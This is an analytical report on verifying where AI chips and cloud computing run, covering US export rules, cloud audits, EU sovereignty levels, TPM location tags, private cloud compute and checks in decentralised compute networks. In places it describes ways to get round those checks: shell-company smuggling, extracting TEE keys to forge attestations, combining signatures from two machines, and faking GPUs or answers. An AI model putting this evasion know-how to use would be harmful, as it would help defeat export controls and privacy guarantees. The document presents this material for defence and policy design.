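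But a company's nationality is evidence of its accountability, not of where its hardware is. The Texan company may use the same local contractors, warehouses and resellers as its neighbour, and the Super Micro indictment is a reminder that a company's own people may be dishonest. The exemption also gives smugglers a motive to buy or set up a company with an American headquarters. BIS would then have the same problem with shell companies in Texas that it already has with those in Singapore.

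BIS accepts a US parent in place of proof of where chips are, but not in place of proof of who uses them. The exemption covers only the five-country requirement, so an American operator that rents out more than the threshold amount of computing power to Chinese companies still comes under the separate control on data centres.

The list of countries also tracks risk only roughly. rebuilding.tech had earlier proposed tighter limits on likely diversion hotspots, and named Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, partly on the basis of modelling. It also named India and the Philippines, which BIS left out, and did not name Brazil. The drug company through which chips reportedly reached Russia was Indian, so the new country requirement would not have caught its purchases. Smugglers can choose a country that isn't on the list, and BIS can add that country only after it notices.

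### A threat in place of a promise

BIS also warns that it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. Possible consequences include restrictions on imports from those countries, new licence requirements, a lower status in the US export-control system, and blacklisting or temporary export bans for the people and firms involved.

This lets BIS influence a government without believing its assurances. If Malaysia could lose part of its semiconductor trade, it has a strong reason to police its data centres, but also a reason to keep quiet about what it finds, since a large smuggling case might look like proof of tolerance. BIS's summary of the rule includes no test for distinguishing a state that tolerates evasion from one that can't detect it, and Johari's request for a list suggests that Malaysia is at least partly the second kind. BIS would get more honest reports if it made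 clear that it won't punish governments for disclosing cases they act on.

Governments on the list also have reasons to see it as part of a wider negotiation. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced that the rule was written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury and the National Security Council. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that the rule appeared as President Trump left for the Philippines and China. Anwar then raised Malaysia's position with Trump in Manila, and with the Secretary of State and the US Trade Representative. An assurance from such talks may be better evidence of what a government will concede for trade and investment than of what is happening in its data centres.

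### How the affected governments replied

Malaysia accepted the rule in practice but disputed how far US conditions should reach. Johari told operators on 18 November to comply and said the rule would give investors "clear direction", according to AsiaOne. He also planned to ask Washington how licensing would work and what the rule meant for data centres that serve third parties, the two things an operator in Johor most needs to know before signing its next customer.

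Anwar was less accommodating. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that he would accept a US condition that American companies' chips made in Malaysia go only to the United States, but not conditions that stopped companies from China or elsewhere from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. The BIS rule instead covers advanced chips entering the five countries and the data centres that use them, so his acceptance gives BIS no assurance about who rents computing power in Johor. He does apply a similar idea about nationality, though, since he would let Washington set terms only for American companies.

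On 6 December Anwar called the restrictions quite worrying but said the situation was under control for now. Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026) reports that he had left two ministers to assess the effects. Singapore replied more guardedly that it was reviewing the controls, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026).

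### The location condition that BIS dropped

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 also sorted companies by nationality, but it let some foreign companies earn better treatment with evidence. It split the Data Center Validated End User programme into universal and national versions, according to Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Universal status was for companies headquartered in the United States' closest partners. Companies from any country that Washington did not consider a concern could apply for national status. Those that met the same security requirements could each buy computing power equal to as many as 320,000 advanced GPUs over two years, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

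National status was the version that required applicants to be able to verify, for instance by pings, that their chips had not left the approved country. A Malaysian operator with good evidence could therefore have qualified for a very large cluster. Neither a government's certificate nor the operator's nationality would have been enough to meet the condition.

BIS asked for much less from companies based in the closest US allies. Under one licence exception, it accepted a signed certificate from the company that would own the chips instead of any measurement. The company signed once, promising not to pass the chips to prohibited users or to companies based outside the allied group without permission. The text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) required the exporter to send that certificate to BIS only if the company was receiving a cumulative 253,000,000 TPP, equal to about 16,000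 H100s.

Small orders were a weaker point because a single company could receive about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. Rebuilding.tech notes that a smuggler can set up a shell company online for a few thousand dollars. Ten such companies could have collected 17,000 H100s a year without being subject to the location condition. Rebuilding.tech proposed cutting the allowance to about 200 chips in the riskier countries unless the chips had approved security features, which would have limited the ten companies to about 2,000.

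The AI Diffusion Rule's main requirements were due to take effect on 15 May 2025, but BIS told its enforcement officials that month not to apply them, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). BIS so never had to decide how precise a ping must be, or what to do about an approved operator whose chips stopped responding. Industry and several US allies had protested against the rule, mostly for reasons unrelated to location checks. The rule set limits for most of the world, while the new country requirement adds five countries to those that already needed licences.

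BIS could bring back regular location checks without reviving the rule, by asking for them as a term of approval when a Malaysian or Japanese company applies for a licence to equip a site in Johor. It can't do this with an American company next door, which doesn't have to apply. If Congress passes the Chip Security Act, the American site will need a security mechanism too, but Commerce could let the company meet that requirement by certifying its own chips.

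## When is a cloud provider's word enough?

A hospital in Munich that rents computing power usually picks a region, which is a group of data centres that the provider runs in one area, such as Frankfurt. The contract promises to keep the hospital's data there. Few customers check the location any further, and for many the promise is enough.

Such promises have exceptions. Large providers typically promise not to move a customer's content out of the chosen region unless the customer's service requires it or a government lawfully orders it. The promise may also cover only storage, not computing. Microsoft and Amazon both sell AI services with an option that sends each request to whichever region has spare capacity. A hospital that chose this option could have its records stored in Frankfurt while a GPU in another country processed them.

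The hospital could time signals from its own virtual machine to a nearby landmark server. That would show where the virtual machine runs, but not where the provider keeps backups and logs, or where the staff who can log in are sitting.

### What the auditors examine

Providers back their promises with reports from outside auditors. The most common is SOC 2, which the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants defines. The provider describes its system and its security controls, and an accounting firm gives an opinion on them. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one day, and a Type 2 report covers whether they worked over several months.

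Some governments run their own schemes. FedRAMP approves cloud services for US federal agencies. C5 is a catalogue of criteria from Germany's federal cybersecurity office, and accountants report on whether a provider meets them. France's cybersecurity agency runs SecNumCloud and decides which services qualify.

| Scheme | What the auditor examines | How often | How it treats location |
|---|---|---|---|
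| SOC 2 (Type 2) | Whether the provider's own controls worked | Usually yearly | The provider documents its sites; the auditor may visit some to test physical security |
| FedRAMP | US government controls, through records, interviews and technical tests | Before approval, then yearly, with monthly security scans | The High level requires US territory or US jurisdiction; assessors rely mostly on records and settings |
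| C5 | The German criteria and the provider's description of its service | Usually yearly | The provider must disclose its locations and let customers choose among those on offer |
| SecNumCloud | French requirements, including who owns the provider | Qualification for up to three years, with yearly audits | Data must stay in the EU; auditors check documents and sites |

None of these schemes includes signal timing as a standard test. An auditor who visits Frankfurt can confirm that the building exists and holds servers, which is better evidence than an address on a form. But looking at a server doesn't show whose data is on it, so the auditor has to rely on the provider's settings and logs.

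The reports also have gaps. If a cloud company rents space in another company's building, its SOC 2 auditor may leave out the landlord's controls and refer readers to the landlord's report. A report for the year to September also doesn't cover November. Providers often fill that gap with a "bridge letter" stating that nothing important has changed, so for those months the customer is relying on the provider's word.

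### Where the machines stand and whose orders the operator obeys

An audit can establish that a server is in Paris, but that doesn't settle whether an American court can obtain the data on it. The country where the server is located can send police into the building, but a country with jurisdiction over the operator can get the data without entering the building, by ordering the operator's staff to copy it and hand it over. The US CLOUD Act of March 2018 allows American authorities to demand data from companies under US jurisdiction even when the data is stored abroad, as ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* explains.

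Asked by a senator, Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, said he could not guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to the US authorities without France's explicit consent, according to it-daily's *Microsoft*. The Sénat's *Convocation* (2025) had scheduled his hearing before a French Senate inquiry into public procurement for 10 June.

Carniaux added that this had never happened. According to heise's *Not sovereign*, he explained that Microsoft carefully checks every American request and can refuse those that are formally unfounded, but must comply with valid ones. Microsoft also wants to tell the customer concerned, but must first ask the US authorities for permission. PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access* reports that Microsoft commits by contract to resist unfounded requests, and that its transparency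 reports show no European company affected.

Microsoft's reply helps customers judge how likely a transfer is. A hospital with ordinary patient files may reasonably conclude that US investigators have little interest in them and that Microsoft would contest a vague demand. The reply doesn't help a ministry that needs to rule out access altogether. The transparency reports are also the provider's own statements, and secrecy orders can limit what it publishes.

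Carniaux's admission is stronger evidence than most claims providers make about themselves. He made it under oath and against his employer's commercial interest, to a parliament examining how the French state buys technology.

Microsoft also sells a Sovereign Public Cloud. According to BornCity's *Sovereign EU cloud debacle*, Microsoft promises that data stays in Europe, that European staff control access and that customers control the encryption. Encryption helps most with stored data, because a provider without the key can hand over only unreadable files. But an AI model normally has to work on decrypted data, so a customer using the provider's GPUs needs further protection during processing.

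### How the EU marks location and legal control separately

In October 2025 the European Commission began a tender for cloud services for EU institutions, grading bidders on more than the location of their data centres. The Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance* sets out eight objectives and five levels, from SEAL-0 (no sovereignty) to SEAL-4 (full sovereignty). The data objective includes keeping storage and processing in Europe, while a separate legal objective includes exposure to foreign laws with cross-border reach, such as the CLOUD Act.

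A bidder's overall level is the lowest it reaches on any objective, and the tender required at least SEAL-2. Suppose an American-owned provider keeps everything in Belgium and reaches SEAL-4 for data but only SEAL-1 for legal control. Its overall level is SEAL-1, so it is disqualified, however good its evidence of location. The Commission also calculates a score, but only to compare the bidders that have passed.

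The minimum was not especially strict, because a bidder could reach SEAL-2 on the legal objective by setting up a separate entity with limited exposure to foreign export controls. Bidders did not need complete insulation from non-EU law until SEAL-3. The European Commission found SEAL-4 of little use for now, because Europe depends on foreign chips and other hardware.

Evaluators had to judge bidders largely on the bidders' own answers, supporting documents and public information. The tender asked 43 questions, 19 of which applied to every technical layer of the service, and the evaluators also had to examine subcontractors and suppliers. The European Commission acknowledges that relying on self-declaration took its staff considerable effort, and suggests standardising the questions and evidence.

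The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), proposed on 3 June, would extend a similar approach to public bodies across the EU. It states that providers have launched tailored "sovereign" versions of their services, but that foreign laws could still apply to these services and someone could still disrupt them. The Act was still a proposal on 18 November, according to European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026).

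The proposal has four assurance levels. All of them require infrastructure in the EU, although at level 1 the public body can ask for something else. The levels differ much more in how they treat foreign control, according to the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026):

- **Level 1:** a foreign-controlled provider can qualify. It must guarantee that its home country doesn't require it to report software flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them.
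- **Level 2:** a foreign-controlled provider must show that it has measures to prevent foreign access to customer data and foreign disruption of the service.
- **Level 3:** foreign control is a bar unless the Commission has accepted the country concerned.
- **Level 4:** foreign control is a bar without exception.

Two providers in the same Paris building could therefore submit identical evidence of location, and only the European-owned one could reach level 4. The EU treats American courts' power to compel an American parent company as the risk, while under US export rules the Bureau of Industry and Security treats that power as a reason to waive a licence.

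European ownership doesn't remove the risk entirely, because American courts can still issue orders to a French provider's subsidiary in Virginia. At level 2 and above, auditors must therefore check that such a subsidiary can't access customer data or instruct staff in the EU to disclose it.

The amount of checking depends on the level. At level 1, the provider assesses itself, publishes a statement of conformity and takes responsibility for it. A national authority reviews the evidence, unless the provider is a small or medium-sized business, in which case every member state must recognise the statement automatically. Levels 2 to 4 require an independent audit, with access to data and premises, and an annual review. The provider chooses and pays the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result, and the auditor can't have sold the provider related services in the previous 12 months.

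To determine who controls the provider, the auditor traces its shareholders up to the ultimate owners, and the provider must list anyone with at least 5% of the capital or votes. The auditor also looks at vetoes, board appointments, loans and long supply contracts. Most exporters could not examine a customer nearly this thoroughly.

For location, the European Commission lists more conventional evidence: street addresses, leases, property deeds, delivery notes, asset registers, network diagrams and logs. To show that data stays in the EU, a provider can offer its data-residency contracts, so its promise to keep data there is part of the evidence that it does. The list doesn't include measurements of signal delay.

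The list is only indicative, so an auditor could add a latency test. If a server replied to a landmark in Frankfurt within 0.5 ms, it would be within 75 km of the landmark, and the nearest point outside the EU, in Switzerland, is more than 200 km away. The test would cost very little and wouldn't depend on the provider's paperwork, though it would locate only the machines that answered.

At level 2, the auditor should ask a foreign-controlled provider for proof that it is "unable to comply, legally, technically and operationally" with a request for customer data. Carniaux told the senators that Microsoft has to comply with valid requests. For an ordinary Microsoft region in France to pass, Microsoft would therefore have to show that a separate European operation, or keys that only the customer holds, make compliance impossible.

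Many public bodies would never ask for that proof, because those whose work doesn't help to preserve public order would need only level 1. The European Commission expects that most public services won't need the highest levels. Irion (2026) argues in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* that the design is more likely to preserve the status quo than to open the market. According to European Parliament Research, critics outside the EU instead see the proposal as discriminatory and worry about losing access to European customers. Both objections have some force, because the proposal is lenient towards foreign providers at level 1 but excludes nearly all of them at level 4.

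### A location tag in the server's security chip

An auditor visits once a year, while a cloud's management software can move a virtual machine between servers in seconds. In 2015, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards body, published a proof of concept for keeping such moves within a chosen country. The proof of concept uses the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip on many servers that stores and signs measurements.

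An administrator chooses a tag for each server, such as "Germany, Frankfurt", and writes a hash of it into the TPM. When the server starts, it records its firmware, its hypervisor and the tag's hash in TPM registers. Until the next restart, software can add to these registers but can't overwrite them. A checking service gets a signed report of the registers from the TPM, as in other hardware attestations. If the values match the approved ones, the service lists the server as trusted and located in Frankfurt.

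The customer's policy might allow a workload to run only on trusted servers tagged "Germany". The management software then won't start the workload on any other server or move it to one. A stricter version encrypts the workload and releases the key only to a server with the right tag, so anyone who bypassed the management software would have a file they couldn't run.

The signature proves that the TPM holds the tag the administrator wrote and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the tag was correct or that the server has stayed in the same place. If a company tagged a server "Malaysia" in Johor and then shipped it to Shenzhen, the server would start up, sign the same tag with a fresh nonce and pass the check. The tag also belongs to the server, not to its accelerators, so someone could remove eight GPUs and the tag would still be valid.

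The method is still useful against mistakes, which probably cause more misplaced data than fraud does. It would stop a load-balancing program from sending the Munich hospital's work to Virginia because Frankfurt was busy. But the customer has to trust the administrator and the company's procedure for changing tags when it moves equipment. An export officer can't rely on either if they suspect the company.

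### When the promise is good enough

The hospital can accept the region commitment mainly because its provider has little to gain from breaking it. Suppose the hospital pays €300,000 a year and the provider could save 10% of that by running the work in a cheaper country. The provider would gain €30,000 a year and risk its reputation with every European customer that has to keep data in the EU. Many employees would also have to know about the move, and any of them could report it.

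Liability strengthens a provider's word less than customers may expect. Cloud contracts commonly cap damages at about a year's fees, which comes to €1.50 per patient for a hospital with 200,000 patients. Regulatory fines are a bigger threat, since EU data-protection law allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover for unlawfully transferring personal data abroad. The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would also let customers seek compensation for any loss caused by a provider breaking the Act's sovereignty rules, and it sets no cap of its own.

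Audit rights matter only if somebody can use them. EU data-protection law requires contracts to allow inspections when a provider processes personal data, but a single hospital lacks the staff and bargaining power to inspect a global cloud company, and will usually get a SOC 2 report instead. Banks have stronger rights and can share the cost of an audit. Under the proposed Act, national authorities could inspect premises, copy records and question staff, so small customers would benefit from checks they couldn't make themselves.

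The provider also has to be free to tell the truth. An honest company under a secrecy order can't tell its customer what the order covers, so a good reputation doesn't help a ministry that mainly fears a foreign government. Such a ministry needs evidence about who controls the operator, or a system in which the operator can't read the data.

Unlike the hospital's provider, an operator in Johor that wants to rent GPUs to Chinese companies could lose income by naming its customer accurately. At $2 an hour each, 5,000 H100s bring in about $88 million a year. The operator's statement about who uses the chips is therefore weak evidence, even if an auditor has confirmed that every server is in the building. An officer can give more weight to a statement that costs the operator money, such as a report that 800 of its H100s serve a company in Shenzhen and that it needs a licence.

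## What do privacy-preserving and decentralised systems accept?

A ministry that fears court orders to its cloud provider needs a system that stops the provider from reading its data. Apple, Google and Meta promise something similar to ordinary phone users, whose requests sometimes need a larger AI model than a phone can run. These users can't negotiate audit rights or visit a data centre, so software has to check the evidence on their behalf before each request goes out.

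### How a phone checks a server

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to run AI requests from iPhones, iPads and Macs on servers built with its own chips. End-to-end encryption of the usual kind wouldn't work, because the model has to read a request to answer it. In the design that Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes, the device encrypts each request only to servers that have proved which software they run:

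1. Apple puts a hash of every server software release in a public log. Entries can only be added, so Apple can't delete one without outsiders noticing.
2. Each server has a private key that its security processor, the Secure Enclave, never releases. Apple issues a certificate for that key after inspecting the server.
3. The phone receives a short list of servers, with their certificates and hardware attestations.
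4. The phone checks the certificates and looks for the attested software in the log. It encrypts the request only to servers that pass.
5. One of those servers decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the request.

The phone is therefore the verifier, and the public log holds its reference values. If an Apple engineer secretly changed the software to copy users' requests, phones would not send data to servers running it until somebody added the new version to the log. The log can't stop Apple from openly releasing bad software, but it keeps a permanent record that outsiders can find.

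Apple promises to publish the software within 90 days of logging it or when a relevant update becomes available, whichever is sooner. Until then, outsiders may have only the hash. Researchers eventually get the compiled programs, a simulated server that runs on a Mac, and source code for some of the security-critical parts.

Apple also tries to stop an attacker who has compromised one server from choosing a victim. Another company's relay hides the phone's IP address, and the request carries a single-use credential that doesn't identify the user. If Apple had 5,000 servers and each phone encrypted its request to 20 of them, one compromised server could read about 0.4% of requests, but the attacker couldn't choose whose.

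### What the user still has to trust

The procedure removes the need to trust individual Apple administrators, but the user still depends on several parties:

- Apple designs the server chips, issues their certificates and writes the phone software that checks them. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), by a security firm, argues that attestation gives users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the keys.
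- The supply chain has to deliver unaltered servers. Apple takes high-resolution images of the components before it seals each server and sets a tamper switch, and its staff check the server again on arrival. An observer from outside Apple monitors the process.
- Somebody has to inspect the published software. A log that nobody reads would deter very little.
- The relay company must not help Apple, or an intruder, to match requests to users.

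Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026) point out in *Mind the Gap* that outsiders can't independently verify Apple's hardware checks. The observer helps, but users have to trust the observer too.

In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, on servers with Nvidia GPUs, Intel processors and Google's Titan security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says an append-only ledger lists all the Google hardware in the service. For parts that could leak user data if compromised, the software attestation relies on at least two independent manufacturers, so a key stolen from one shouldn't be enough to deceive a phone. But users now also depend on Google's physical security, and a flaw in a chip that handles decrypted data could still expose that data.

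Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026) reports that Apple's head of security engineering explained the extension at an industry conference that month. Apple said it would phase in the full protections during a summer preview. InfoQ (2026) adds that Apple's own servers still run alongside Google's, and that the companies haven't disclosed which Google Cloud regions they use. A user may therefore have strong evidence of which software handled a request but no public information about which country it ran in.

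Google's own service, Private AI Compute, gives the phone less to check. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) describes the service after a 100-person-day review by ten consultants from the security firm NCC Group. The phone encrypts its request with a public key built into its software, and an internal Google system called Keystore holds the matching private key. Keystore decrypts data only for servers that have a token from another Google system, Borg Prime, which checks a server's attestation before giving it one.

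The phone therefore relies on Google's systems to check Google's servers. Anderson and colleagues conclude that this protects users well against a rogue administrator, but that Google as an organisation could still expose their data by having Borg Prime issue a fraudulent token. They consider this power unavoidable because Google also designs the AI chips that process the decrypted requests. Computing on encrypted data would remove the problem in theory, but the known methods are far too slow for AI models.

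Apple could also build a dishonest chip, so the two companies require similar trust in their hardware. But to run dishonest software on honest hardware, Apple would have to put that software in the public log for phones to accept it. In the Google design that the consultants reviewed, a phone wouldn't detect a fraudulent token. Google already published hashes of its server programs and planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence too.

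WhatsApp's Private Processing shows why inspection matters. It runs on AMD and Nvidia hardware, according to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025). Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) explains that the phone checks the attested measurements before it opens a session. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues, including eight of high severity that could have let attackers bypass the privacy guarantees. The attestation could have been valid throughout, since it identifies the software but doesn't detect mistakes in it.

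### When the server may be in a basement

Apple, Google and Meta are large companies with guarded buildings, but a start-up or an anonymous operator can make the same privacy promise from a server at home. That server's trusted execution environment (TEE) will produce an equally valid signature, even though the operator can open the machine. Researchers have extracted attestation keys with about $1,000 of equipment, in one case in about 15 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. They then forged an Intel report with nonsensical measurements, and it still verified at Intel's highest trust level.

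The problem is most serious where users and the operator are strangers or competitors. Flashbots builds trading infrastructure for Ethereum, a blockchain (a ledger that many independent computers maintain together). One of its services lets traders upload secret trading programs to a TEE that Flashbots operates. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* explains that a trader can check what software the machine runs, but not whether the operator could physically attack it. A leak could put a trader out of business if their income depends on one specialised strategy.

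The operator may not need to extract a key. It could run the trader's program on its own server, rent a second server in a respectable data centre, and combine genuine signatures from both so that they appear to come from one machine.

### Evidence that the machine is in a data centre

Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach use the term "Proof of Cloud" for cryptographic proof that a confidential program is running on hardware in a known provider's facility. The customer can then judge whether that provider would allow anyone to open the server. Several methods now supply some or all of this evidence.

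Google offers a simple way to check the location of a virtual machine protected by Intel's TDX. Intel's certificate for each report contains an identifier for the physical machine, and Google keeps a public register of its machines' identifiers. Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* explains that a verifier can look up the identifier to find the machine's zone and the date when Google last provisioned its certificates. A field in the signed report ties it to one virtual machine, so an operator can't substitute a report from a different customer's virtual machine.

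Flashbots has added this check to its verification software, so a user can now tell whether one of its services runs on a Google machine or might be in someone's home. But the register is Google's own statement about its inventory, covers only Google's machines, and may contain a date that is months old. Flashbots would prefer Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement, which would let any hosting company sign a statement that a particular machine belongs to it. Intel has published the design, but *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that the tools hadn't yet shipped.

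An ownership statement can remain valid when the provider no longer has the server. If a thief takes a server from the data centre and restarts it without a factory reset, the server keeps its identity and can go on producing valid evidence until the provider revokes the statement or it expires. The evidence therefore depends partly on the provider's stock control.

Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, designed a more thorough check called data-centre execution assurance. It combines the processor's report with one from the server's security chip, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM). Their stronger version is for a customer who rents a whole physical server from a provider but has to prove its location to somebody else:

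1. When the server starts, the processor measures the host software, including the hypervisor and a virtual TPM, and records the results in the physical TPM. The cloud provider has certified that TPM as its own.
2. The virtual TPM creates a signing key that works only while those measurements match the approved values.
3. The confidential virtual machine puts a hash of the signing key in its own report, which Intel's attestation system signs.
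4. The verifier sends a nonce and collects both reports. It checks that the nonces, the key and the software measurements in the two reports agree.

This addresses the trick in which an operator runs the program at home and borrows TPM reports from a rented cloud server, because the two reports should refer to different keys. The cloud server's key also stops working if the operator changes the host software to help with the deception. The provider's certificate identifies the server, which measurements alone can't do because two servers with identical software produce identical values.

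Rezabek and colleagues built a prototype on Google Cloud and timed each operation 500 times. A virtual TPM report took about 0.3 seconds, the processor's report 0.05 seconds and the comparison 0.2 seconds, for a total of about 0.6 seconds. Their slower measurements, from a physical TPM and a server outside Google's cloud, would add up to nearly 1.9 seconds. Either delay is acceptable for a check at the start of a session. They also prove mathematically that the two reports must come from one machine, assuming the attacker controls only software.

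Availability is a bigger obstacle than speed. Rezabek and colleagues compared five cloud providers, and only Google offered everything the method needs for both virtual machines and whole servers. AMD's SEV-SNP doesn't yet record measurements while a virtual machine is running, so the method can't use it the way it uses Intel's TDX.

All these methods require the customer to trust the cloud provider again. Rezabek and colleagues try to limit that trust to physical custody: the provider must keep attackers away from the hardware and certify its own machines honestly, but the customer need not trust the hypervisor. They argue that a large provider has much more to lose than to gain from attacking its own servers. The argument is persuasive for most customers, because a physical attack takes several people and leaves traces.

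Users of an ordinary rented virtual machine, though, must trust the provider with more than custody, because it also runs the virtual TPM. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* adds that Google supplies the start-up firmware without publishing its source code, and passes some configuration data to the virtual machine through an unmeasured channel. It argues that Google could use either to insert a back door. It also notes that in 2023 the US government issued more than 11,000 national security letters, which demand records from companies and forbid them to tell anyone. A provider might have to obey such an order even if it would never choose to attack its customers.

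### A register that no single company controls

The Proof of Cloud Alliance is building a shared database of machines at hosting companies that offer no signed statement of their own. iExec's *Proof of Cloud* names 11 members, including Flashbots, Phala Network and Secret Network. Members check that a machine is in a professional data centre, link its hardware identifier to that place, and must jointly approve each entry.

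At an Ethereum conference in 2025, members of the alliance carried out their first ceremony on five machines owned by the hosting companies OVH and Leaseweb. According to zkVerify (2025), another member, they sent random challenges, verified the machines' Intel reports live, compared hashes of the results and exchanged files for later audits. These steps are good evidence that the five machines were genuine and responding at the time. But all of them can be done remotely, so the evidence of location has to come from the alliance's audits and visits.

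The method is hard to apply on a large scale. The 10,000 accelerators in the Johor example would fill about 1,250 eight-GPU servers, 250 times as many machines as the first ceremony covered. The alliance has planned two further levels, based on data-centre execution assurance and continuous monitoring. However, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that only the human checks were in operation and that the public couldn't yet search the register. Several members also run networks whose machines need to pass, which gives them a reason to be lenient with one another.

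### Checking the answers when anyone can join

Some networks let anybody connect a computer and earn tokens, a digital currency the network issues. The owners may be anonymous and keep their GPUs at home, where no data centre operator can vouch for them. Such a network can check the work the computer does, or test whether the machine matches its owner's description.

Repeating each job on several machines is the most direct check. Suppose that 30% of operators belong to one dishonest group and the network gives every job to three operators chosen at random. All three belong to the group with probability 0.3³, or 2.7%. If the network investigates any disagreement, the group can get a false result past the check only in those cases. If the network accepts the majority's answer instead, two dishonest operators are enough, and the group can get a false result accepted about 22% of the time.

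Repeating a computation with several operators protects the accuracy of the answer but not the secrecy of the data. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* notes that each extra operator makes an undetected error less likely but adds another place where a secret can leak. Repetition therefore suits a public scientific calculation much better than patient files. It also triples the cost in this example.

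A network can save money by repeating only a random sample. If it rechecks a share p of all jobs, an operator who cheats on n jobs escapes with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a system rechecks 5% of jobs, an operator who fakes 50 answers has a 0.95^50, or about 8%, chance of going undetected. After 90 fakes, the chance is about 1%. But an operator who fakes a single valuable answer goes undetected 95% of the time, so a customer with one important job should pay to have the whole job run again.

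Many networks also make operators deposit a stake of tokens, which they lose if a check catches them cheating. If each fake answer saves an operator $0.60 of computing and the chance of a check is 5%, cheating loses money on average if getting caught costs more than $0.60 / 0.05 = $12. The operator mustn't be able to predict which jobs the network will check. As with re-run training, the network has to tolerate small differences between results from honest operators' GPUs, which might let an operator pass the check using a cheaper, compressed version of the model.

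A checker who expects every answer to be right may be tempted to approve them all without rechecking them. Truebit, an early design for outsourced computation, addressed this by planting errors and rewarding the checkers who found them.

Other networks accept an answer unless someone challenges it within a set period. If someone does, the operator and the challenger compare their intermediate results at the halfway point of the calculation to see whether they first disagree in the earlier or later half. They keep halving the disputed part until one step remains, which takes about 20 rounds for a calculation with a million steps. The blockchain can then repeat that step to show who was right. One honest challenger is enough, provided they are watching and can obtain the data.

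### Testing whether the hardware exists

An operator may be paid for having a GPU available even when no customer is using it, which gives operators an incentive to claim GPUs they don't have. In 2024 io.net, a marketplace for spare computing power, found that participants had registered fake ones to collect rewards. The information machines reported about themselves had been too easy to change, so io.net added recurring tests that make each machine perform work suited to a real GPU.

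Such a test works best when cheaper hardware can do the work, but too slowly to finish in time. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, which it reads at about 3,350 gigabytes a second. The network could send a seed, have the machine fill 70 gigabytes with numbers calculated from it, and then ask for a result that depends on all of them. Reading them once takes an H100 about 0.02 seconds. A gaming card with 24 gigabytes would have to fetch the other 46 from the server's main memory, which takes about 0.7 seconds over a typical 64-gigabyte-a-second connection. Internet delays are usually too short to hide that difference.

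The numbers must be slow to recalculate, or the gaming card could produce them again instead of storing them. The network should also challenge all of an operator's GPUs at once, because the operator might otherwise use one real H100 to pass the test for several invented ones. Even a perfect result shows only that the H100 was available during the test. The operator could run the next customer's job on a cheaper card, so the network still needs to check a sample of the answers.

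### Mathematical proofs of an answer

A proof of inference shows cryptographically that the model an operator committed to produced a given output from a given input. This would show whether the operator had substituted a smaller model. It works like the cryptographic proofs of training that AI regulators might one day accept, but covers a single answer.

The main difficulty is the time needed to generate a proof. The 2024 system zkLLM needed up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a language model with 13 billion parameters, while a GPU can complete the pass in a fraction of a second. The method is therefore more practical for small models, or for a few answers that decide large payments, than for ordinary chat. The proof also doesn't show where the computer was or whether the operator kept a copy of the input.

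Some services advertise a similar-sounding proof that shows much less. ZkVerify checks mathematical proofs that software has correctly verified a TEE's attestation. This makes attestations cheaper to use on a blockchain, with transaction fees that zkVerify says are over 90% lower than on Ethereum. But the proof shows only that the attestation's signature was checked correctly, and doesn't cover the AI model's calculation. If an attacker forged the attestation with a stolen key, the proof would still correctly confirm that the signature was valid.

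### Witnesses who put money at risk

Networks that pay for coverage in particular places also have to check location. They can use other participants as landmark servers. The network doesn't know these participants either, and some may be working with the machine's owner, so they also have to put down a stake.

Suppose nine randomly chosen witnesses time the replies of a machine that claims to be in Singapore, and the network assumes that at most two of them are dishonest. To rule out China, the network needs three witnesses to report replies too quick to have come from there, because at least one of the three must then be honest. If an attacker controls 10% of all witnesses, the chance that it controls three or more of the nine is about 5%. If it controls 30%, the chance rises to 54%.

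An attacker with a 10% share would probably succeed at least once in 20 attempts, so the network should require several passes in a row and treat failures as a warning. Requiring two consecutive passes would cut the attacker's chance to about 0.3%. Stakes help less than they seem to, because the network can punish a witness only if it knows who lied. A falsely slow reading looks like ordinary congestion, though a falsely quick one may stand out.

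Flashbots' *Cloud Runtime Assurance & TEE Attestations* (2025) considers rough location estimates as another way to show that a TEE is in a known data centre. Rezabek and colleagues later chose the TPM instead, partly because network noise makes timing inaccurate. The noise matters less for a network that only requires a machine's country or continent.

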